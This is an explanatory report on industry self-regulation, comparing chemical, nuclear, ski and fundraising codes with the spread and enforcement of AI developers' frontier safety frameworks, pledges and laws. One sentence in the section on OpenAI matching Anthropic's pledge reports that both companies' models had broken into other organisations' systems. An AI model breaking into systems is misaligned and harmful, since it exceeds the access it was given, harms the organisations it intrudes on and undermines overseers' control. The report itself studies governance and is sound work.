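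Matching each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That is a fall of around 15 per cent, if the 69 per cent figure implies a starting rate of about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants. If firms with hidden safety problems were keener to join, matching would understate the benefit. But the larger estimate fails if pollution rules also made firms replace old, leak-prone equipment.

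They also estimated that accidents involving process safety or a breach of the codes fell by 5.75 per 100 plants. That is larger than the fall in all accidents, which is a reason for caution about the exact numbers. It is possible only if other accidents increased, the two estimates rest on different samples, or at least one of them is imprecise.

Even the smaller estimate implies worthwhile savings, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put at $180 million a year. That would be about 4 to 6 per cent of the industry's annual losses from accidents, which their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, put at $3 billion to $5 billion.

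The evidence is consistent with Responsible Care having made plants safer without making them cleaner. A likely reason is that accidents harm the firm more than pollution does. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and gets into the newspapers, whereas a plant can legally release toxic chemicals for years without most people noticing. A firm that learned at an association meeting how to prevent explosions would have had good reason to use what it learned, even if nobody checked.

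### When outside auditors arrived

Critics had long blamed the programme's weakness on self-assessment, and in 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would certify every member. The scheme started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. The requirement applied only to members, which gave researchers a second chance to measure the programme's effect.

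Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect either.

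Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), an early draft of the emissions study, found different results in pounds and in percentages. In a simple comparison, the emissions gap between members' plants and other plants narrowed by about 58,000 pounds a year after certification, a statistically significant change. In percentage terms, members' emissions fell no faster than other plants'. Members had started with higher emissions, so an equal percentage cut removed more pounds.

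Auditing may have made little difference because the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing progress, while the programme still set no limit on emissions. The auditors also visited the company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, but one could have certified Calder's tank-testing procedure without asking about the storm drain.

By 2002 American law also required about 75 per cent of the activities in the original programme, up from 13 per cent in 1988. If non-members had to do most of the same things, we wouldn't expect members to stand out. Members also had three years' notice of the audits, and any that improved in those years would have made the effect of certification look smaller, because their improvement would count in the "before" period.

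The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* reports a 6 per cent reduction in hazardous air pollutants and a 39 per cent reduction in the intensity of sulphur oxide emissions. Both figures may well be accurate, but like the first row of the solvent table, they don't show whether membership had anything to do with the reductions. Showing that would take figures like those in the table's second row.

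All these studies concern the American version of Responsible Care. According to *Voluntary Codes*, a collection on private governance, the Canadian version was more rigorous than many others, and many national chemical associations did not make participation a condition of membership.

### Certified factories and ski resorts

The association modelled its audits on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Studies of ISO 14001 have been more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues review several and regard Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) as the most systematic. Both studies followed certified and uncertified facilities over time and found that the certified ones reduced their emissions more. King and colleagues (2005), however, found that certification signalled to outsiders that a facility was working on its management system, but was not associated with lower emissions.

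Some earlier, more favourable studies deserve less weight. One surveyed only certified firms, so it had no uncertified firms to compare them with. In two others, the people who judged whether ISO 14001 had helped were probably the managers who had chosen it.

The audits for ISO 14001 and Responsible Care are very similar, but facilities applied for ISO 14001 individually, while the chemical association imposed its audits on every member. This difference may explain why an audit might work for one and not the other. A manager who volunteers to pay for an audit may already intend to cut emissions, and the audit could help her do so, or she might have done it anyway. Potoski and Prakash tried to allow for this, as did Toffel, but it is hard to rule out entirely, and the disappointing results from compulsory certification make it more plausible that willingness explains some of the benefit.

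The American ski industry's programme, Sustainable Slopes, had no audit. The National Ski Areas Association founded it in 2000, when resorts were resisting plans that would have restricted their expansion in national forests. High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action* reports that a 2004 evaluation by Rivera and deLeon found no outside oversight, specific standards or sanctions. Participating resorts were more likely than others to get a poor score from a coalition of conservation groups.

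The comparison was made at one date, so it shows which resorts took part but not how taking part affected them. The resorts with poor scores may have had them before 2000. The scores also reflect what conservationists care about. If the groups marked resorts down for expanding, and resorts that hoped to expand most needed a green reputation, the result would be the same even if the programme had no influence. The result is still a problem for skiers who choose a resort because it has signed. The programme has grown from 177 resorts at the time of that report to more than 200, according to NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes*.

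### Why weak codes attract poor performers

Responsible Care and Sustainable Slopes both attracted firms with worse records than their peers. We should expect this when signing costs little and nobody checks whether members comply. The amounts below are invented and show what a firm gains each year from belonging to an association with a code.

| | Cleaner firm | Dirtier firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being a member | $50,000 | $200,000 |
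| Cost of doing what the code requires | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Gain from joining if nobody checks | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Gain from joining if the association checks and expels | $30,000 | −$100,000 |

Membership is worth more to the dirtier firm because regulators and campaigners are more likely to target it. If nobody checks, it can get the benefit of membership without spending $300,000, so its incentive to join is four times the cleaner firm's. With inspections and a real threat of expulsion, it would have to spend the money to remain a member, so it would not join.

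*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) distinguishes several problems with such codes. Adverse selection means the wrong firms join. Moral hazard means firms make less effort once they have joined. Free riding means firms benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it, whether or not they belong to the association.

If outsiders find out that dirty firms have joined, membership should lose its value, and the cleaner firms might leave. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into Responsible Care between 1991 and 1996, and no sign that clean firms were leaving to protect their reputations. Perhaps outsiders didn't know which members were dirty, since King and Lenox had to do a good deal of work to match plants to firms and adjust for size, even in an industry with unusually detailed public records.

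An association that took in the worst polluters and made them improve would do far more good than one that admitted only clean firms, which would look excellent in any comparison but might not prevent a single spill. The problem with Responsible Care was that its members, which started out dirtier than other firms, cut their pollution no faster.

### Inspection by firms that share the risk

American nuclear operators had a stronger reason to watch each other, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant. Joseph Rees wrote a 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, and King and Lenox report his conclusion that the institute greatly reduced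 the risk of accidents.

The chemical companies also shared a reputation, but King and Lenox think this gave them a weaker incentive. They needed to protect the public's opinion of them, which an association can try to improve through advertising as well as by reducing pollution.

INPO also had a powerful regulator behind it, which Rees described as a "gorilla in the closet". It twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could inspect the plant itself, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry had fewer firms to watch than the chemical industry, and because government regulation limited competition between them, an operator had less to lose by helping another.

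INPO's success can't be tested by comparing members with non-members, because nearly every firm in the industry joined at about the same time. The commission also had strong reason to supervise plants more closely after Three Mile Island. A historian can trace how INPO's inspectors got a particular plant to change, but can't easily say how much of the overall improvement would have happened under the commission alone.

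The programmes differ in who checks members and what can happen to one that fails.

| Programme | Who checks | What a failing member risks | Members compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Slopes | Nobody from outside | Nothing specific | Worse scores, at one date |
| Responsible Care to 2004 | Mostly the member itself | Expulsion, which never happened | Pollution no better and perhaps worse; fewer accidents |
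| Responsible Care from 2005 | Independent auditors | Losing certification and perhaps membership | No clear effect of the audits |
| ISO 14001 | Independent auditors | Losing the certificate | Lower emissions in some studies |
| INPO | Staff of the institute and of other operators | A report to a regulator that can close the plant | No comparison available |

King lists the features that effective programmes tend to share in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business. They rely on the coercive power of governments or campaigners, judge compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members somewhere to discuss and change the rules. The table fits this list fairly well, but it covers too few programmes, in industries that are too different, to show which feature matters. Responsible Care's record after 2005 suggests that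 third-party checks aren't enough without the other features.

Monitoring helps most when inspectors check the outcome the code is meant to control, such as solvent levels in the river, as well as the firm's procedures. Disclosure lets customers and regulators act on the findings, which matters because associations are badly placed to punish their own members. Competition law often restricts the penalties that rival firms can agree to impose on each other. Expulsion is the obvious remaining penalty, but it deters only members who believe the association would use it. An expelled plant keeps running, and the association loses its influence over it unless a regulator or a large customer treats the expulsion as a warning.

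### When the profession loses control of its code

Nash, who has catalogued the environmental codes of American trade associations, finds that they appeared only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy. Associations in those industries issue codes partly to keep the power to make their own rules, a power that British fundraisers lost.

The Institute of Fundraising, fundraisers' professional body, first wrote the Code of Fundraising Practice in 1983. Its detailed rules required fundraisers, for example, to tell the truth about the people they were helping, and barred them from taking commission or using a free gift to make someone feel guilty enough to donate. In May 2015 a 92-year-old charity volunteer, Olive Cooke, took her own life. Newspapers blamed the number of appeals she had received, but the coroner found no such link. An investigation by the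 Fundraising Standards Board concluded that she had probably received about 3,000 appeals in a year, and that a quarter of the charities she had supported appeared to have passed on her details. Reporters then found telephone fundraisers putting pressure on elderly people, including some with dementia.

MacQuillin and Sargeant (2018), in *Fundraising Ethics*, note that the worst breaches came from the largest charities, which people might have expected to set an example. Senior figures at those charities admitted they had not properly supervised their fundraisers, many of whom worked for outside agencies. A parliamentary committee held the trustees responsible. The government had meanwhile persuaded Sir Stuart Etherington, who ran the main association of English charities, to review the system. He recommended that a new Fundraising Regulator take over the code and that lay people set its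 rules instead of fundraisers. Both changes took effect in July 2016.

The scandal shows that a detailed code didn't prevent serious misconduct. We don't know whether charities would have behaved even worse without one, because nobody compared them with similar charities that the code didn't cover. Although the profession lost control of the text, the regulator had made only a few small amendments by 2018, so charities were working under much the same rules that the largest of them had broken.

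MacQuillin and Sargeant doubt that the transfer will make fundraisers behave better. They argue that people more readily follow a code they helped to write, and that the old code had never become part of fundraisers' working lives. Only 2,578 of Britain's roughly 20,000 fundraisers had completed the institute's qualifications, which were among the few ways to learn the code formally. They also object that the regulator now both writes the rules and judges breaches. In British advertising, by contrast, people from the industry write the code and a separate body enforces it.

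Their first argument would be stronger if fundraisers had kept to the code while they controlled it. A possible compromise, as in advertising, is for the profession to draft the rules and somebody else to decide who has broken them. Counting complaints before and after 2016 would not easily test either arrangement, because the scandal probably made charities more careful and donors quicker to complain, regardless of who controlled the code.

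## How safety frameworks have spread among AI developers

AI developers still write their own safety frameworks, unlike British fundraisers, who lost control of their code after a scandal. Each framework usually covers a few dangers from the developer's most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each danger, the developer sets a threshold, an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous, and promises to test its models for it. If a model comes close, the developer adds safeguards, such as restricting who can use the model or tightening security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Many developers also promise to delay a release or stop development if their safeguards aren't good enough.

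OpenAI's framework, for example, has two thresholds. If a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, OpenAI rates it High and must add safeguards before releasing it. If a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, OpenAI rates it Critical and must have safeguards in place during development too.

### Counting the frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish one, and four more companies joined later. METR, the non-profit that first proposed such policies, lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It checks them for nine elements, including thresholds, security for model weights, and conditions for halting development. The last column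 shows the total of its findings for each developer.

| Developer | Framework | Public by | Elements (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | August 2024 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | August 2024 | 9 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | March 2025 | 7 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | March 2025 | 5 |
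| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | March 2025 | 9 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | March 2025 | 9 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | March 2025 | 4 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | March 2025 | 9 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | March 2025 | 8 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | March 2025 | 6 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | March 2025 | 5 |

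Anthropic's date is the month of publication. The others are the dates of the METR reports that first covered each framework, so some frameworks were probably published several months before the dates in the table.

METR lists a company once it has published a framework for severe risks, even if the framework is a draft, as xAI's was in an earlier edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list leaves out IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A researcher with looser criteria could include both, which would raise the total from twelve to fourteen.

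A stricter test could be whether each framework contains what the companies promised in Seoul. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below them. METR found that only six of the twelve frameworks had thresholds as well as conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Some of these companies have since weakened their conditions. By the end of 2025, between six and fourteen of the twenty signatories (30 to 70 per cent) had adopted a framework, depending on the test.

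The adoption rate also depends on which developers are counted as potential adopters. The Seoul signatories are the obvious group, because they promised to publish safety frameworks, but they don't include DeepSeek or Alibaba. Adding those two lowers the rate from 60 to 55 per cent. Counting only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, raises it to 100 per cent.

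Twelve is still the best count of developers with published frameworks for 2026, though it may be slightly low. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, examined nine companies using evidence up to 3 June. It found no public framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its old name, Zhipu. But Mistral and Z.ai are only two of the eight signatories missing from METR's list, and one of the other six could have published a framework since December 2025.

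### A shared deadline

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March and again in December. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published by March, as had two of the four later ones, NVIDIA and (inferred by elimination) Magic.

METR's August 2024 report compared three frameworks. If those were the only ones public at the time, nine of the remaining 17 signatories published theirs over the next seven months. At the same monthly rate, about five of the last eight would have published by December 2025, but none did. The report may have left out other frameworks that already existed. Even if three of the nine were already public in August 2024, we would still expect about four more by December 2025.

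In the Bass model, each adoption makes the next more likely, so the pressure to imitate should have been stronger than ever after March 2025, when 60 per cent of signatories were already on METR's list. But publications halted, and a deadline explains both the halt and the cluster of publications before it. Similarly, in the earlier example of suppliers who never learned what their rivals had done, the number of customers asking for a code explained adoption.

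The last eight signatories may also have been reluctant from the start. The commitments contained no penalty for missing the deadline, and 40 per cent of signatories missed it, so those that met it were presumably more willing.

Imitation may still have played a part before the deadline. A company that had promised a framework could wait for its rivals to publish theirs, then copy their level of ambition. To test this, a researcher would need the exact date of each publication and some of the drafts. She could then check whether companies that published in the final week had changed their drafts after reading the frameworks already published.

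Companies that never signed the Seoul commitments would provide better evidence of imitation, because they had no deadline to meet. The twelve companies that METR lists as having published safety frameworks are all signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published nothing by June 2026, although they could see a dozen examples. But METR built its list around the Seoul commitments and might have overlooked a company that hadn't signed. Companies that sign pledges are also likely to be more willing to publish anyway, so comparing signatories with other companies can't show how much the pledge itself achieved.

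The early adopters may also have influenced the pledge. Three months after Seoul, METR found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds and conditions for halting, which the Seoul text also requires. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the text probably came out of negotiations with AI companies in the weeks before the summit. Some later adopters may therefore have followed Anthropic's example without deciding to, by keeping a promise to two governments.

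### The industry association and the templates

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Like the American Medical Association, the Forum sets conditions for membership. According to its *Membership* page, a member must publicly acknowledge that the most capable models pose risks to public safety and society, and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release.

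All six members have frameworks, compared with six of the 14 Seoul signatories outside the Forum. But the condition can't explain much of this difference. The Forum admits only companies with a proven ability to build or deploy the most capable models, and governments and journalists watch those companies most closely. All six members also signed in Seoul.

Amazon and Meta may have joined the Forum without a framework. They joined on 20 May 2024, a day before the Seoul announcement, and neither appeared in METR's comparison that August. If they had none, the Forum either accepted something less or did not yet require one.

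The Frontier Model Forum has probably had more influence on what goes into frameworks. Its *Publications* page lists a brief on the components of safety frameworks from November 2024, three months before the deadline, when many signatories must have been drafting theirs. A brief on thresholds followed on 7 February 2025, too late to help much with first versions. Longer reports on testing, safeguards and outside assessment came out between April and August 2025, in time only for revisions.

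METR offers two example frameworks, one for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. METR's *Published company policies* describes them as illustrations, not recommendations. Companies may also use METR's comparisons of published frameworks as a template, since these show what other companies have included.

Some of the wording seems borrowed. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", Anthropic calls them "Capability Thresholds", and Amazon calls them "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft and OpenAI both reserve their top rating for a model that could help an expert "develop a highly dangerous novel threat".

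It is harder to tell who copied whom. The OpenAI text that METR quotes comes from an April 2025 revision, which came out after Microsoft's framework. OpenAI had an earlier version, so a researcher would have to check whether the phrase was already there. Both companies could also have taken it from a third document. Microsoft had already promised in Seoul to produce a framework, so copied wording can't explain why it has one.

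### The Chinese commitments

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed a separate set of commitments, which the Future of Life Institute attributes to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry. The academy published them in 2024. Signatories agree to define realistic baselines for safety risks, run regular security tests, evaluate their models in fields such as health care and finance, and assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields.

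These commitments resemble parts of a safety framework, but none of the three companies has published its own framework. A researcher would count all three as adopters if the measure were signatures, but none if it were published frameworks. Neither measure would show whether the companies do the testing.

Z.ai is the most informative case because it also signed the commitments in Seoul, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. It answered the Institute's survey, and its chief executive signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, so it isn't avoiding the subject. The Institute's reviewers criticise it for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance. If the company is relying on the government in this way, a Chinese government rule would probably influence it more than further examples from Western developers.

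### Laws that followed the companies

The twelve frameworks were all public by March 2025. California's SB 53, the first American law to require one, passed that September, so it can't have caused any of the twelve. The frameworks may have contributed to the law. CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds that under all of them developers are expected to write a framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The strictest American proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

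| Measure | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A voluntary way for developers to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2025 | Measurable risk levels, at least one of which the model has not reached |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | A duty to comply with the framework as well as publish it, with civil penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
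| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Compulsory outside evaluation |

California and New York each considered requiring AI developers to undergo outside evaluation, but dropped the idea. The final versions of their laws require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

SB 53 seems unlikely to produce many new adopters, because its full duties cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimated that the law applied to between five and eight companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all of which already had frameworks. Brookings thought that no existing model had used enough computing power to qualify, but the United States Studies Centre counted three.

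The law has a clearer effect on revisions. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published fuller frameworks or updated old ones as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic added a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, in which large-scale harm includes more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in SB 53. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which predates SB 53, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

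xAI's version of August 2025 uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. That was a month before California's governor signed SB 53, but American bills with thresholds between 50 and 100 deaths and the same sum were already in circulation. The company may have taken its figures from one of them.

In Europe, the developers that signed the code are not always the ones that have published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign but published a new version of its framework in April 2026. Mistral had still published no framework by June 2026, despite signing both the code and the Seoul commitments. It may have an internal one, but CSIS reads the code as requiring it to publish at least a redacted version.

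### A pledge that named a rival

In September 2026 OpenAI gave a clear example of one AI developer imitating another. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models and committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the developer. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), by the news agency ANI, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match the commitment.

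The evidence of imitation here is direct, not inferred from a curve, because Altman promised to match a pledge that Anthropic had already made. No law or summit had set a date for such a pledge. But both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave each of them a reason to accept more outside scrutiny. Anthropic's pledge may have affected only the timing and form of OpenAI's. The case also involves just two companies, and so far each has only made a promise.

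Later that month, six developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the accord's four points centred on internal controls and independent audits. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in many respects as a path to self-regulation, but thought it left some questions unanswered.

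All six signatories already had frameworks, so the accord did not increase METR's count. Their signatures are also poor evidence that they copied each other, since the President had invited them to the same meeting. Any effect of the accord should appear in whether they hire auditors and what those auditors are allowed to see.

By mid-November, ten companies and six governments had backed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, as they had in Washington. Mistral and Cohere also signed, but Google and Meta did not. France and Canada, where Mistral and Cohere are based, were among the six governments, but the United States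 was not. Companies may therefore be responding more to their own governments than to their rivals, though with ten signatures this is only a guess.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says they modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. Stockbrokers generally have to belong to FINRA to do business with the public, and a government agency oversees it. Without compulsory membership or government oversight, the new body would look more like Responsible Care in its early years, when chemical companies faced few consequences for ignoring its codes.

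### What revisions do to the count

Anthropic had issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy by November 2026, five of them since February of that year. METR's count records only each developer's first adoption, as the American Bar Association's list does for states. Anthropic therefore appears once, from September 2023, and a developer would still be counted even if it removed all the thresholds from its policy.

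Of the five developers whose frameworks the Future of Life Institute examined in June 2026, four had revised them in the previous year (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). OpenAI's framework has all nine of METR's elements, but the company last revised it in April 2025. If a researcher counted only frameworks revised in the previous year, OpenAI's would be excluded, and the adoption rate would fall even though no company had abandoned its framework. The rate fell in the same way for the accountants when their federation began to require the latest version of its code.

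Requiring a framework to have particular contents would be fairer, but the researcher would need to keep every version and decide which changes matter. Even the twelve frameworks of 2025 vary widely in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded them against a detailed standard and found a median score of about 18 per cent.

Frameworks are also hard to count when a company changes the name or maintains more than one document. Meta called its first framework the Frontier AI Framework and its second the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and Anthropic now maintains two documents for different purposes. Counting companies instead avoids this problem, but mergers complicate that count. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so researchers will have to decide whether to treat xAI or SpaceX as the possible adopter.

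### Why a curve forecasts little

Twenty signatories are too few for a reliable forecast. Eight of them had no framework in March 2025, and none of the eight had published one by December. This is consistent with each company having anywhere from no chance to a nearly 40 per cent chance of publishing one in a given year. Even at the higher rate, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the eight published in those nine months. By December 2027, there would be 12 adopters at the lower rate and about 17 at the higher one.

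A curve fitted to the earlier data would be no better at predicting adoption, because most of the rise came around one deadline and the data don't show when governments will set another. The group of possible adopters could also change if a company stops building its own large models or a new company catches up with the leaders.

The channels give more useful predictions, since each should reach different companies. The table sets out what would count against each prediction.

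| Channel | Who should adopt next | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Few new adopters, because likely members already have frameworks | A company publishes its first framework shortly before it joins |
| Templates | Smaller developers without their own policy staff | New frameworks share almost no wording with METR's or the Forum's texts |
| Pledges with a deadline | Willing signatories, in the weeks around the deadline | Signatories publish at a steady rate, or companies that signed nothing publish just as often |
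| Chinese government | Several Chinese developers at about the same time, after an official request | One publishes alone, soon after a foreign rival and without any official request |
| American state laws | Developers that grow past the legal limits on revenue and computing power | Developers publish long before they reach the limits, or pass them and publish nothing |
| Matching a rival | Companies that compete directly with Anthropic and OpenAI, such as Google | No direct competitor accepts embedded evaluators within a year, or smaller companies do so first |

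Mistral has more formal reasons to publish a safety framework than any other company without one, having signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris call. If it publishes soon after European regulators start asking for its framework, that would support the view that reluctant developers respond mainly to law. If it publishes before any regulator asks, that would suggest that customers or peers mattered more than that view allows. If it still has not published one by the end of 2027, its signatures will look like symbolic adoption.

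The prediction that companies will invite outside evaluators to match Anthropic may be hard to test, because the same companies could also hire outside auditors under the White House accord. A researcher would have to tell the two groups apart. Announcements that mention a rival's pledge, as Altman's did, would help.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will cover many of the same large developers as California's, so companies will probably revise existing frameworks more often than they publish first ones. If many companies that had resisted every voluntary pledge publish their first frameworks, this prediction will have underestimated the law's reach.

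A change in federal law could also test whether developers would maintain safety frameworks without being required to. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that the White House considers cumbersome. If Congress does so without imposing a similar requirement, US law would no longer oblige developers to publish their frameworks, though those that sell in Europe would still have a reason to. Companies that kept revising their frameworks in detail would probably have some use for them. If most companies let their frameworks go out of date, the laws had probably been keeping them current.

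## Whether AI developers do what their frameworks say

A developer can revise its framework every few months and still ignore it when a release is due. The evidence on what developers promise is much better than the evidence on what they do, because anyone can read a framework. Outsiders learn what a company does mainly when it chooses to tell them, when something goes wrong, or when a decision is too expensive to hide.

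### What the frameworks promise

METR's comparison of December 2025 shows which promises developers are readiest to make.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
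| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve developers promise some kind of oversight, but four don't say what would make them stop developing a model. METR also counts intentions, so a company gets credit for accountability if it says it intends to set up some form of oversight.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI graded the same twelve companies' frameworks more strictly. They scored each framework from 0 (no mention) to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider", which a company can hardly break.

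SaferAI scored Anthropic highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere lowest, at 8. The median was 18. The six frameworks with all nine of METR's elements scored between 18 and 34 per cent, so frameworks with the same number of elements can score very differently. METR credits Cohere's framework with accountability, but SaferAI gave it only 7 per cent for governance.

A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54 per cent. This combined score can be higher than any single company's. For example, if one company scored 80 per cent on audits and zero on thresholds, and another did the reverse, each would average 40 per cent, but a company that copied the better half of each would score 80 per cent.

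SaferAI's researchers suggest that the gap has different causes in different areas. A company that adopted the best available governance practices would score 75 per cent on governance, while the median score is 20 per cent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, although banks have employed internal auditors for decades and AI developers could presumably do the same. On risk analysis, a company that adopted the best available practices would score only 39 per cent. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they will accept, and perhaps nobody yet knows how to do this well.

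The 54 per cent measures what companies have been willing to write, which may be more than they could carry out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leaders. A company with less capable models can promise a strict response to dangerous abilities without expecting to need it soon. G42, for instance, scored 90 per cent for promising annual external audits. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall.

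The scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores are also low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding, so a score of 18 per cent doesn't mean that a company does 18 per cent of what it should.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some of their promises. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling its pace from 2020–2024 rates. The new version refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal councils with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". xAI had promised that outside testers would try to defeat its safeguards, but now says only that it may share unredacted documents with such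 testers. Neither company published a clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether they had learned something or only wanted more freedom.

### What companies disclose about their conduct

SaferAI's researchers accept that a company may do more or less than its framework says. Their one example of a broken promise is xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing the results of its evaluations. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability also exceeded limits in the draft of xAI's framework, and the final version, published in August, omitted those limits. This order of events is hard to reconcile with a framework that controls releases, even though the draft was not a commitment.

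In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments covered matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting a model's limitations. A broader study of conduct, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), divided them into 30 indicators. It gave a company a point for each indicator it had met, according to the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024.

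The 16 companies averaged about 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Security for model weights was the weakest area, averaging 17 per cent.

Some figures differ between parts of the paper. The abstract gives the overall average as 52 per cent, but the company totals in the appendix average 53. The appendix also gives an average of 23 per cent for weight security, about six points higher than in the main text. That whole difference comes from Palantir, one of only 16 companies, which scores zero in the main text and 100 per cent in the appendix.

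A company can follow a practice without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company might reasonably not disclose how it protects its model weights from theft. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security in the main text, but some of them may have had good security that they didn't describe, and others barely develop models.

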